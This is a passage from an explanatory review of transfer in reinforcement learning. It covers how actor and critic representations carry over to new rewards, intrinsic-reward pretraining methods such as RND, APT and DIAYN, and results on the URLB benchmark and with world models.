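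In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) offer a clue to why a critic trained on the wrong reward might be useful. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. They gave some agents one body for both actor and critic and others two separate bodies, then estimated how much information the features held about various quantities. These are the changes for PPO when the bodies are separate rather than shared.

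| What one can tell from the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features hold far more information than the actor's about which states follow one another, which makes sense because a state's value depends on what comes next. The actor's features mostly encode what matters for choosing an action. Halvagal and colleagues found the same pattern in their PPO network.

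Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assembly line on which an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The actor's most compact representation has only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's tracks how many parts are left to inspect, which determines the remaining reward, but not whether the current part is defective. If a new reward were given for rejecting red parts, both networks would have to learn to detect colour, which neither representation includes. Real networks don't compress this completely, but the example shows how training on one reward can discard information needed for another.

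Knowledge of which states follow one another remains correct when only the reward changes, so these results fit Wołczyk's finding that the critic accounted for a large share of transfer. The connection is still a guess, because Garcin and colleagues never changed the reward, and their critics estimated the values of states from images, while Wołczyk's rated actions from coordinates. Garcin's measure also shows only that the information is present. A new output head might be unable to extract it, which would fit the failure of the frozen critic.

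A critic can also influence what data the agent collects, because its estimates shape the updates of the actor, which determines that data. In one study, giving only the critic an extra training objective led the agent to visit states that were more informative for that objective, although the actor and critic shared no weights. In most cases this reduced performance. A critic kept from an old reward might bias exploration in the same way, in addition to giving wrong values.

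### Choosing among old policies

An agent that has learned many tasks can explore a new one with its old policies. Wołczyk and colleagues compared four rules for the first 10,000 steps of a new task: act at random, use the policy from the preceding task, pick an old policy at random for each episode, or try all the old policies and keep using the one that gets the most reward on the new task. They combined these rules with several methods for protecting old skills, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. The table gives average forward transfer over a sequence of 20 tasks, in which the agent goes through the ten tasks twice.

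| Method | Random actions | Preceding policy | Random old policy | Best old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| EWC | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| PackNet | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Behavioural cloning of the actor | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The combination in the bottom right is the paper's method, ClonEx-SAC, which clones the actor, explores with the best old policy and leaves the critic free to change. Its average success rate over all tasks at the end of the sequence was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for PackNet, the previous best.

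Fine-tuning gains little from choosing a policy, probably because it has lost the policies it learned earlier. After the 20 tasks, its average success rate was 0.05, which is what an agent would get if it could do only the last task.

The selection rule adds less than its success suggests, since picking an old policy at random was almost as good. On a sequence of only ten tasks, with no repeats, choosing the best policy raised forward transfer for behavioural cloning only from 0.41 to 0.44. If the first half of the longer sequence went the same way, forward transfer in the second half rose from about 0.31 to 0.64. Most of the gain came from tasks the agent had already learned, where the best old policy is usually the one for that task. EWC is an exception, since it improved from 0.03 to 0.25 even without repeats.

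Wołczyk and colleagues also calculated the score an agent would get if its transfer on each task matched that from the best single earlier task in the experiments on pairs. That score is 0.44 for the ten-task sequence and 0.55 for the longer one. ClonEx-SAC scored 0.44 and 0.54, so there is little sign that it combined what it had learned from several tasks.

Penalising changes to the critic's outputs as well did not help. Weak penalties had no clear effect, and the strongest lowered forward transfer for behavioural cloning on the ten-task sequence from 0.34 to −0.58.

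### Keeping or discarding the critic

Many methods nevertheless discard the critic. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts only the actor and gives the critic new random weights for each task, which it describes as common practice. C-BET, a method for exploring new tasks with a pretrained policy, doesn't transfer a value function either.

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for starting with a new critic when an agent moves from stored data to live interaction under the same reward. A new critic is inaccurate at first, but it lacks the systematic bias that an old one acquires from long training on the stored data. Because a new critic can also disrupt a good policy, the method first trains it briefly on that data.

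*ACCRUE* keeps both the actor and the critic as a robot learns one assembly task after another. On real robots, this cut the interaction time needed for a new task by 31% to 68.5% compared with training new networks. But keeping the critic contributed little in the one simulated sequence where the researchers tested it separately. Resetting the critic for each of the three tasks lowered the average success rate during training only from 0.854 to 0.841. The drop was about 0.02 on the second and third tasks alone, since there is nothing to reset on the first.

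The critic may have mattered so much less in *ACCRUE* than in Wołczyk's experiment because a large pretrained model proposes the movements and the actor only adjusts them, so the actor has less to learn from a new critic. Another possible reason is that the reward is always 1 for success and 0 otherwise, although the parts and their shapes change.

Critics can be more useful on unfamiliar tasks if they have trained on many tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of improving a pretrained robot policy that follows written instructions. One was to fine-tune the policy on its own successful attempts. Another was to leave the policy unchanged and use a critic to pick the best of several actions the policy proposed. Both improved performance on tasks outside the training set when the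 training tasks were varied enough, but picking actions with the critic helped substantially more. Using the critic to retrain the policy worked better still.

When the policy stays fixed, any improvement on a new task must come from the critic. The critic can evidently evaluate actions for instructions it never trained on, even when the objects are new. Unlike the critics in Wołczyk's experiment, it takes the task as an input and learns many tasks at once, so training doesn't tie its value estimates to a single reward.

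## How agents learn skills without a task reward

An agent that trains on a task reward may learn skills tied to that task. In reward-free pretraining, the agent first trains on a reward it computes itself, such as the novelty of what it sees, and gets a task reward only afterwards. If it then learns a task slowly, the cause can't be skills tied to an earlier task. The self-computed reward is still a source reward, though, so the skills may be tied to that instead.

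An agent can learn skills without a task reward by training on a different signal, called an intrinsic reward. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts intrinsic rewards into three families, based on whether the agent is rewarded for surprise, for visiting many states, or for learning skills that an observer can tell apart.

### Rewards for surprise

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) trains a network f to predict what the agent will see next, and pays the agent for the network's errors:

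r = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ is an encoder that turns each observation into a short list of features. Training it to predict which action led from one state to the next tends to make it ignore details unrelated to the agent's actions. The agent uses f, a model of the environment, only to compute a reward and not to plan, so the policy can learn from that reward by any model-free method.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward by watching random static on a television, because the next frame is always unpredictable. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) instead trains several prediction networks and rewards the agent for the variance between their predictions. With enough data on the static, the networks should all predict the same average frame, so the reward disappears even though none of them can predict the actual next frame.

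Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future at all. Their method, RND, starts with a network f that has random weights and never changes. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent meets, and the reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network's prediction error is small for observations like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. A coin toss stops producing a reward once both outcomes are familiar, because the first network's output for each outcome is fixed.

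Burda and colleagues tested this reward alone, without the game's points, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps across 24 rooms on the first level. The agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and found 21 in one run. It also scored points, since it needed keys to open doors to new rooms. But its scores were not consistently high, because once picking up an object had become routine, the agent had no reason to keep doing it. A curious agent may therefore learn to do something useful and then stop, even though a task usually rewards the same success every time.

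An agent trained without a task reward can still get information about the task. If its intrinsic return ends at "game over", it learns to avoid dying, which most games also reward. Burda and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic return continue into the next game, so that an agent that died lost only the time it took to get back through familiar rooms. Agents trained this way explored more.

The reward also shrinks as the agent learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of RND, along with its dependence on how the random network is initialized. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) revises RND to make its bonus more consistent. For transfer, a shrinking reward means the critic is always estimating the value of novelty that is running out. Researchers still use all three rewards. *InDRiVE* (2025) compares them for autonomous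 driving, although its agent relies on a learned world model and so isn't model-free.

### Rewards for covering many states

A simple way to reward broad coverage is to count visits and pay 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. Counts are of little use with images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, measure how crowded the surroundings of a state are instead. Their method is called APT, for active pre-training. It encodes each state as a point z with d coordinates, finds the k nearest points among other recently sampled states, and pays

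r = log(c + (1/k) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖ᵈ)

where the sum runs over those k neighbours and c = 1 keeps the logarithm from going below zero. The formula comes from a statistical estimate of entropy, which is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly.

Suppose the encoder gives each state a single coordinate, a batch contains states at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k is 2. The two nearest neighbours of the state at 1 are at an average distance of 1, so its reward is log(1 + 1) = 0.69. The nearest neighbours of the state at 10 are at distances 8 and 9, so its reward is log(1 + 8.5) = 2.25. As the agent visits the area around 10 more often, the distances there shrink and so does the reward.

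During pretraining, the agent acts and stores its steps, without rewards, in a replay buffer. At each update, it draws a batch of steps, computes their rewards from the distances between them, and trains its actor and critic as usual. The encoder learns at the same time by bringing two altered copies of the same image close together and pushing different images apart. After pretraining, the agent fine-tunes these networks on the task reward in the same environment.

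APT is based on the idea that an agent that visits everything will also visit whatever a later task rewards. To test whether the entropy reward mattered, Liu and Abbeel trained other agents on Ms. Pacman with only a constant reward for staying alive. The APT agent reached nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the console's memory. Its zero-shot score was 687.1, compared with 363.7 for the agents rewarded for survival and 307.3 for random play. Covering many states therefore taught the agent some of what the game rewards, much more than the survival reward did.

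### Rewards for distinguishable skills

Curiosity and coverage usually produce one policy. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train many at once. Their method, DIAYN, gives the policy an extra input z, the number of a skill, and trains it so that an observer who sees only the state can tell which skill is running. The objective is

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S) = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

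H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On the right-hand side, H[Z] is high if the agent practises all its skills equally often, and H[Z | S] is low if the skill can be identified from the state. H[A | S, Z] favours skills whose actions are as random as possible while the skills remain recognizable, which pushes them into separate parts of the environment.

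At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill at random and follows it to the end. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the skill from each state, and q(z|s) is the probability it gives to the right one. The agent's reward is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. Soft actor-critic, with its usual bonus for randomness, then trains the policy on this reward. With four skills, p(z) is 0.25.

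| Probability the discriminator gives to the right skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | log 0.9 − log 0.25 = 1.28 |
| 0.25 | log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0 |
| 0.05 | log 0.05 − log 0.25 = −1.61 |

With four equally likely skills, the agent gets a reward of 0 in a state that gives the discriminator no information about the skill, and the maximum reward is log 4 = 1.39. Subtracting log p(z) raises the reward by the same amount at every step. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible, for instance by falling over.

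The cheetah robot learned to run forward and backward at several speeds, do flips and fall over. To fine-tune on a task reward, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the skill that already earned the most of that reward and continued training from its weights, changing only the reward. On the cheetah, a hopping robot and the four-legged ant, this was faster than training from scratch, not counting the pretraining. Keeping the critic as well as the actor helped further, even though the critic had learned to predict the discriminator's reward. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that this reward was close to the task reward for the best skill. That must be partly because they chose the best skill, and a critic for a randomly chosen skill might have been misleading.

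The objective affects which skills the agent learns. None of the ant's skills walked in a straight line, because the reward is no higher for a straight path than for an equally recognizable curve. On a grid, the objective is higher when the skills divide the states into regions with short borders, because a skill near a border can't act randomly without risking confusion with its neighbour. An experimenter can also influence the skills by giving the discriminator only part of the state, though choosing which part brings some knowledge of the task back into pretraining. When the discriminator receives only the position of the ant's centre of mass, the ant learns skills for moving around, which helped on a navigation task.

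Being recognizable isn't the same as being useful. Four skills that each hold one leg at a different angle could earn nearly the full reward without going anywhere. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, examine METRA, a later method designed to avoid this. In METRA, each skill z is a direction in a learned feature space, and the reward for a step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total distance the agent has moved in direction z. METRA limits how far apart the encoder φ can place consecutive states, so that the encoder can't inflate these distances. The METRA paper presented the method as a departure from mutual information, but Zheng and colleagues show that its encoder approximately maximizes a lower bound on mutual information, while its policy maximizes mutual information plus a term that encourages exploration. Their simpler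 method, based on this interpretation, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks.

### Which policies skill learning can reach

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that maximizing mutual information between skills and states doesn't generally teach an agent every policy that might be optimal. An agent that had learned them all would only have to pick the right one when given a new reward.

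They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected return is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s), where ρ is the policy's distribution over states. Any mixture of two achievable distributions is also achievable, and the set of all achievable distributions is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Every reward has an optimal policy whose distribution is at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward.

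Skills that maximize mutual information also lie at corners, because the objective increases with the skills' distance from their average. Each one is therefore the best policy for some reward. However, all of them must be equally far from the average, and each new skill adds another condition that the average has to satisfy. Unless extra corners happen to lie at the same distance, this limits the number of distinct skills to the number of states, and adding more values of z only produces duplicates. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be up to 10 distinct skills and as many as 1,048,576 corners.

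An agent that only picks its best skill will fall short of the optimum for many rewards. Adding actions to the mutual information objective still leaves some rewards without an optimal skill, and so does training one skill to reach each state-action pair.

### The best starting point for an unknown reward

The main theorem is more encouraging. It concerns the average of the skills' state distributions, which an agent produces if it draws a skill at random for each episode. Let ρ be the agent's starting distribution and ρ* the one it adopts after seeing the new reward. Its cost is its regret, meaning the return it still misses compared with the best policy, plus D(ρ*‖ρ), a measure of how far it had to move:

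D(ρ*‖ρ) = Σ ρ*(s) log(ρ*(s) / ρ(s))

By the theorem, the average distribution of the skills minimizes this cost under the worst-case reward.

The proof first finds the best response to a given reward, in which ρ*(s) is proportional to ρ(s)eʳ⁽ˢ⁾. The opponent then chooses the reward that makes the resulting loss highest. This leaves the distance from ρ to the furthest achievable distribution. By a classical result in information theory, maximizing mutual information also minimizes this distance. Minimizing it is like placing a fire station so that the most remote house is as close as possible.

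Suppose there are three states and the agent can spend all its time in any one of them. The table gives the distance from three starting distributions to each of these extremes.

| Starting distribution | To state 1 only | To state 2 only | To state 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Skill learning produces the first row. An agent trained only on a reward for state 1 would be in the third row, which is a perfect start if the reward stays the same and the worst possible start if it moves. The second row is better than the first if the new reward is likely to be in state 1. The theorem gives a guarantee for the worst case, which doesn't imply good results on the tasks people usually set.

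It also assumes that the agent can learn by moving directly from one distribution over states to another in a single exact step, without collecting data or working out which weights to change. No practical agent can do this. Eysenbach and colleagues call it a very strong hypothetical algorithm and say that computing the step would probably require exploring the environment. The analysis also assumes that the states are discrete, that skills share no weights and that the agent has maximized mutual information exactly.

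DIAYN's fine-tuning experiments don't test the theorem, because they start from the single best skill instead of the average. The theorem supports the idea that varied experience prepares an agent for an unknown reward, but it doesn't show that a pretrained network's weights are easy to retrain.

### When the two rewards differ in size

Liu and Abbeel report that fine-tuning a pretrained value function works best when the intrinsic reward and the task reward have a similar scale. They suspect that a mismatch explains APT's weaker results on Atari games that give rewards often.

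APT divides its intrinsic reward by a running average, so the agent receives about 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its critic learns values of around 100. If the task then gives an average reward of 0.01 per step, the correct values are around 1. Even if each round of updates moved every estimate fully to its target, the old values would shrink by only about 1% per round and would take about 460 rounds to come down. An equal error for every action would do no harm, but the agent corrects its estimates for the actions it takes before those for the actions it doesn't. Its practised behaviour therefore loses value first, and the agent may abandon it, as the corridor agent turned back when its reward was halved.

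Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem in agents that learn skills from stored data. A sudden change in the scale of the rewards shifts the critic's targets abruptly and can cause performance to drop early in fine-tuning. They normalize both rewards to the same mean and spread, and found this crucial for good performance, especially where rewards are frequent. The remedy tells the agent almost nothing about the new task, so its success points to an optimization difficulty and not to skills tied to the intrinsic reward. (Kim and colleagues say that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That holds for rescaling, but shifting the mean can change the best policy if the agent is able to end an episode early, for the same reason that DIAYN has to subtract log p(z).)

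They also reduce the mismatch in content between the pretraining reward and the task reward. Each of their skills, like METRA's, pursues a reward that is a weighted sum of learned features. Given a small sample of steps labelled with the task reward, they use linear regression to find the skill with the closest reward, then fine-tune that skill. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), a forerunner of DIAYN, instead kept the intrinsic reward after pretraining and added the task reward multiplied by 30. Its agent learned to collect a reward in a small grid of four rooms much faster than an agent without pretraining.

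Liu and Abbeel suggest that giving the actor and critic new output heads might help when the old and new rewards have very different scales. In a test on five Atari games, pretrained heads did better than new ones in four. On Alien, for example, they scored 2,614.8 points against 1,755.0. Liu and Abbeel believe the better choice depends on how well the two rewards agree, but the test used only three seeds and didn't vary the scale, so it can't confirm their explanation.

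Liu and Abbeel compared APT with VISR, a method that combines distinguishable skills with successor features. APT did better on games that are hard to explore, while VISR did better on games with frequent rewards. They attribute VISR's advantage to successor features, which let it adapt quickly. APT's critic has to relearn its values even if the pretraining and task rewards are the same size.

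## How well reward-free pretraining does on benchmarks

Researchers first tested APT, DIAYN and the curiosity methods on different tasks and with different learning algorithms, so those results are hard to compare. *URLB: Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tests eight such methods on the same tasks. All eight agents use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the intrinsic reward they pretrain on.

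### Three robots and twelve tasks

The benchmark has three simulated robots with four tasks each. Walker, a two-legged figure confined to a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip. Quadruped, which has four legs and moves in three dimensions, has to stand, walk, run or jump. Jaco is a robot arm that has to reach one of four positions. Walker and Quadruped get rewards at every step, while Jaco gets them only near its target.

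An agent pretrains on its intrinsic reward for 2 million steps, and the researchers save copies after 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps and at the end. Each copy then fine-tunes on each of the robot's four tasks for 100,000 steps. The learning algorithm is either DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action for each state, or DrQ-v2, a version of DDPG for images.

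When training switches from pretraining to the new reward, the algorithm in *The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB)* copies the weights of the actor, the critic and the encoder (the layers that process images) and empties the replay buffer. The instructions for the project's code, as listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, also describe starting from the saved actor and critic.

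URLB keeps the robot and its physics the same and changes only the reward, so it tests transfer to a new reward more cleanly than the Atari variants or the pairs of robot-arm tasks. Because the replay buffer is empty when the new reward is introduced, anything the agent keeps from pretraining has to be in its weights.

The score is the fine-tuned agent's return divided by the return of an expert, an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) lists the experts' returns for learning from images. On Walker's walking task, the expert gets 971 and an agent trained from scratch for 100,000 steps gets 141, a score of 15%. Laskin and colleagues consider the benchmark solved when scores are close to 100%.

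The score does not count pretraining steps. If they are included, the agent uses 2.1 million steps to learn a single task, slightly more than the expert. But one pretraining run serves all four tasks of a robot, so the agent learns all four in 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for four experts.

### Learning from state variables

In one version of the benchmark, the agent observes the robot's state directly as a list of numbers. This version mostly tests whether the agent learned useful behaviour during pretraining, because it doesn't have to learn to interpret images.

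No method solved the benchmark. The best ones scored between 40% and 70%, and Laskin and colleagues concluded that, when learning from state variables, agents with random initial weights were competitive with most of the pretrained agents. Results depended a lot on the robot and the length of pretraining. The table gives returns after fine-tuning for four of the methods, averaged over each robot's four tasks.

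| Pretraining reward | Quadruped, 100,000 steps | Quadruped, 2 million | Arm, 100,000 steps | Arm, 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scratch baseline) | 254 | 254 | 100 | 100 |
| ICM | 265 | 203 | 146 | 120 |
| Disagreement | 286 | 673 | 145 | 128 |
| RND | 315 | 671 | 148 | 113 |
| APT | 307 | 464 | 144 | 113 |

After long pretraining on Quadruped, Disagreement and RND achieved more than twice the return of the scratch baseline, while ICM scored below it. On the arm, all four methods did better after 100,000 steps of pretraining than after 2 million. APS, which combines APT's reward with learned skills, dropped from 165 to 84 there, going from a clear benefit to negative transfer.

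Laskin and colleagues plotted performance after fine-tuning against the length of pretraining across the benchmark, with one curve for each combination of method family (surprise, coverage or distinguishable skills), robot and kind of observation. In 9 of the 18 curves, performance also stayed flat or got worse as pretraining went on. They call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods.

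One reason may be that the robots need different things from pretraining. Quadruped has to learn to balance and move before it can do any of its tasks, and 100,000 steps are probably too few for that. The arm can move from the start but has to find a small rewarded area. An agent that has spent 2 million steps looking for unusual positions may have become worse at trying ordinary ones.

The methods that learn distinguishable skills did worst as a group. After 2 million steps of pretraining, DIAYN's arm got returns of 31, 11 and 19 on three of the reaching tasks, compared with 117, 116 and 94 for the scratch baseline. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the agents learned too few skills (DIAYN had 16 in this test) and that those skills weren't useful. Many simulated robot environments end the episode when the robot falls, which pushes every skill towards staying upright. URLB's episodes have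 a fixed length, so the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. If that is right, these agents failed because they had little competence to transfer, and better fine-tuning wouldn't have helped.

### Learning from pixels

In the other version of the benchmark, the agent sees only camera images. Most methods lost 20% to 50% of their performance compared with learning from state variables, but the scratch baseline, which starts from random weights, did even worse. It scored 17.7% on average, while Disagreement scored 39.0%. Laskin and colleagues take this as evidence that much of what pretraining supplies is a way of turning images into useful features (a representation), which an agent that observes state variables doesn't need.

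The average includes one domain where pretraining with Disagreement did not help. Disagreement raised the score from 13% to 40% on Walker and from 15% to 55% on the arm, but on Quadruped the agent scored 22%, slightly below the 25% of an agent trained from scratch. Pretraining with RND raised the Quadruped score to about 43%.

Pretraining from pixels could also seriously hurt performance. After 1 million steps, agents pretrained with APT, APS or SMM (another method that rewards coverage) scored below the scratch baseline on all 12 tasks, though some of the margins were tiny. On the arm, APT's returns were between 0 and 6, against 23 to 40 from scratch, and they were just as low after only 100,000 steps of pretraining. APT had helped the arm when it learned from state variables, so the problem probably came from the pretraining's effect on the image encoder rather than from the skill at covering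 states.

### The same curiosity with a world model

Rajeswar and colleagues argue that model-free agents do badly on URLB because every part they pretrain depends on the intrinsic reward. The actor learns to collect that reward, the critic learns to predict it, and the encoder learns whatever helps them both. None of them has to learn how the robot moves, which is the only thing that stays the same across tasks.

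They tested this by giving the agent a world model, a set of networks that predict what follows each action. Their agent is based on DreamerV2, which trains its actor and critic on sequences that the world model generates. This agent isn't model-free, but its actor and critic must adapt to the same change of reward. These are the average scores from pixels. Each of the last three rows adds one change to the row above.

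| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 from scratch | 17.7% |
| DrQ-v2 pretrained with Disagreement | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2 from scratch | 28.2% |
| DreamerV2 pretrained with Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| Keeping only some of the pretrained parts | 83.1% |
| Planning before each action | 88.9% |
| A different intrinsic reward | 93.6% |

Plan2Explore is a version of Disagreement adapted to a world model, so the second and fourth rows use nearly the same kind of curiosity. It was worth about 21 points to the model-free agent and 48 to the agent with a model. The three later changes, two to the adaptation stage and one to the intrinsic reward, added 17 points between them. Most of the improvement over the earlier methods therefore came from having a model to pretrain. (The last figure uses stronger agents as its experts on some tasks and weaker ones on others. With URLB's original experts it works out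 at about 95%.)

The comparison favours the world model in one respect. During fine-tuning, both agents get 100,000 steps in the real environment, but DreamerV2 can also practise on as many imagined steps as compute allows. Some of its advantage may therefore come from extra practice on the new reward rather than better retained knowledge. However, imagined practice without pretraining added only 10 points, and such practice helps more when the agent's model is already accurate.

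With a world model, longer pretraining now improved performance for all three families of intrinsic reward, up to 2 million frames. In a further test, most of the methods held steady or improved up to 5 million. Additional experience makes a model of the physics more accurate, whatever reward led the agent to collect it. It also keeps changing the actor, but doesn't necessarily make the actor a better starting point for walking or reaching.

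Even the world model was incomplete, evidently because curiosity had not taken the agents through everything the tasks required. Rajeswar and colleagues let some agents learn to predict the task reward during pretraining, without affecting exploration, and then had them plan with the model before any fine-tuning. These agents beat DreamerV2 trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but scored well below the same planner after fine-tuning. The more fine-tuning changed the model's predictions on a task, the worse the original model did relative to the fine-tuned one (a correlation of −0.62).

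### Which pretrained parts to keep

Rajeswar and colleagues also copied different combinations of the pretrained parts into the fine-tuned agent and averaged the results over all their pretraining methods.

| Part kept | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Actor | Slight gain | Large gain | Loss |
| Critic | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Wołczyk and colleagues found the opposite for critics in robot-arm tasks, where an old critic was the most useful part to keep. Those critics had learned from related task rewards rather than curiosity. Here, the world model also already captures what follows what, so a pretrained critic has less to add. Rajeswar and colleagues attribute their result to the mismatch in scale and content between the intrinsic and task rewards, and suggest that rescaling the critic's predictions might help. They didn't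 test this, so their experiment doesn't show whether the critic's values were wrong or just wrongly scaled.

They ran a better-controlled test of why the pretrained actor hurts performance with the arm. They enlarged or shrank the rewarded area around the target and left everything else unchanged, including the maximum reward. The smaller the area, the more it hurt performance to start from the pretrained actor instead of a random one. From watching the agents, they believe the actor pretrained to explore tends to swing the arm far from its starting position, whereas the targets are usually closer. A random policy stays near the start and finds them more often.

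The pretrained arm moved competently but habitually went to the wrong places, and the sparser the reward, the longer it took to receive any signal that could correct this. Agents that could already predict the reward before fine-tuning also had an advantage on the arm, but not on either of the two legged robots, where rewards are easy to find.

Rajeswar and colleagues point to successor features as a way to make critics transferable. Behavioural foundation models use a similar idea. They take a description of the reward as an input and can adapt to a new reward without changing their weights.

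### A benchmark with little left to solve

Average scores on URLB from pixels are above 90%, which leaves little room to tell good methods apart. Rajeswar and colleagues also criticize the benchmark for using an almost identical environment in both phases, which makes it easy for a model-based agent to benefit from what it has learned. This similarity is the benchmark's main virtue for isolating a change of reward, but it makes the benchmark less useful for predicting how a pretrained robot would perform in a new building.

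They therefore also fine-tuned their agents on versions of Walker and Quadruped with delayed actions, added noise and legs of varying length. Pretraining in the original environment still beat training from scratch for 100,000 frames. On Quadruped with mild or medium disturbances, it even beat training from scratch for 1 million frames. These tests change the dynamics as well as the reward, so they are better evidence of robustness than of skills that serve several goals.

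Pretraining is still not routine for the kind of robot that URLB simulates. Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, observe that researchers often train each walking skill from scratch, even though a robot's skills probably have much in common. They propose pretraining a network on that common knowledge and using it to initialize ordinary actor-critic learning with PPO.

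### A policy that keeps covering the environment

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli et al., 2026) offers a different explanation for the weak results of model-free pretraining. An agent rewarded for novelty explores one region until it becomes familiar, moves on to another, and may later return to the first because its networks have partly forgotten it. Its replay buffer is varied by the end of pretraining, but its final policy may visit only one region. Fine-tuning usually starts from that policy, so more pretraining doesn't necessarily give a better start.

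Their method, ROVER, trains a single policy to spread its own visits as evenly as possible. In an environment with a finite number of states, it minimizes

J(π) = Σ d(s)²

where d(s) is the policy's discounted share of time in state s. A policy that divides its time equally among 100 states has J = 0.01, while one that stays within 10 of them has J = 0.1 at best. ROVER learns a model of the transitions to calculate how each change to the policy would alter d. To stop the policy from exploiting gaps in this model, it assigns unexplored regions to an artificial extra state with its own cost. After pretraining it passes on only the policy and the encoder, so a model-free algorithm can do the fine-tuning.

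Pratticò and colleagues compared ROVER with RND, APT, SMM, CIC (which learns distinguishable skills) and a method that maximizes entropy. The environments were small grids of rooms and corridors, which the agents observed as exact positions or as images. In a maze and in a row of five rooms, ROVER covered every state sooner than the other methods. Its finished policy could then cover them all again with about a tenth of the samples.

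The target reward in the transfer tests was −1 per step until the agent reached a goal. In a two-room grid, DDPG learned faster when it started from ROVER's policy than when it started from scratch or from the policies of the other four methods tested there. In the row of rooms, an agent trained from scratch learned much more slowly when the goal was further away, but distance made little difference to the pretrained agent. ROVER also sped up DDPG and soft actor-critic when they learned from images.

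These grids had at most 153 states, and Pratticò and colleagues designed them around the narrow passages that give the older methods trouble. They present the experiments as a diagnostic, not as a measure of what ROVER can do at scale. None of the experiments used URLB's robots, so ROVER's results can't be compared with Rajeswar's 93.6%.

The experiment that best explains the gains replaces the sparse reward with one based on the agent's distance from the goal at every step. An agent that observed exact positions then learned no faster with ROVER's policy than from scratch. The policy had helped by finding the sparse reward, which was no longer necessary. With images, pretraining still made learning much faster, presumably because of the encoder. The difference between URLB's results with state variables and with pixels also suggests that the encoder helps, though Pratticò and colleagues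 didn't transfer the encoder and the policy separately.

They also tested the steps that each method had stored during pretraining, which URLB discards. They labelled these steps with the new reward and trained agents on this data alone. The returns below are from CQL, an algorithm designed for learning from stored data. A return of −80 or −300 means that the agent never reached the goal.

| Source of the data | Two rooms, goal in second | Five rooms, goal in fourth | Five rooms, goal in fifth |
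|---|---|---|---|
| RND | −80 | −300 | −300 |
| APT | −80 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC | −17 | −21 | −300 |
| ROVER | −17 | −21 | −26 |

In the two-room grid, CIC's data was as good as ROVER's, although its policy was a worse starting point for fine-tuning. CIC had gathered the experience needed to reach the goal, but copying only its networks did not transfer that experience. The ranking also depends on the learner. When Pratticò and colleagues trained DDPG on the same stored steps, CIC's data did better than ROVER's on the two most distant goals. Their explanation is that DDPG benefits from CIC's more evenly spread steps, while CQL benefits from ROVER's many repetitions of the route from the start.

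## Using a pretrained policy to explore for a new reward

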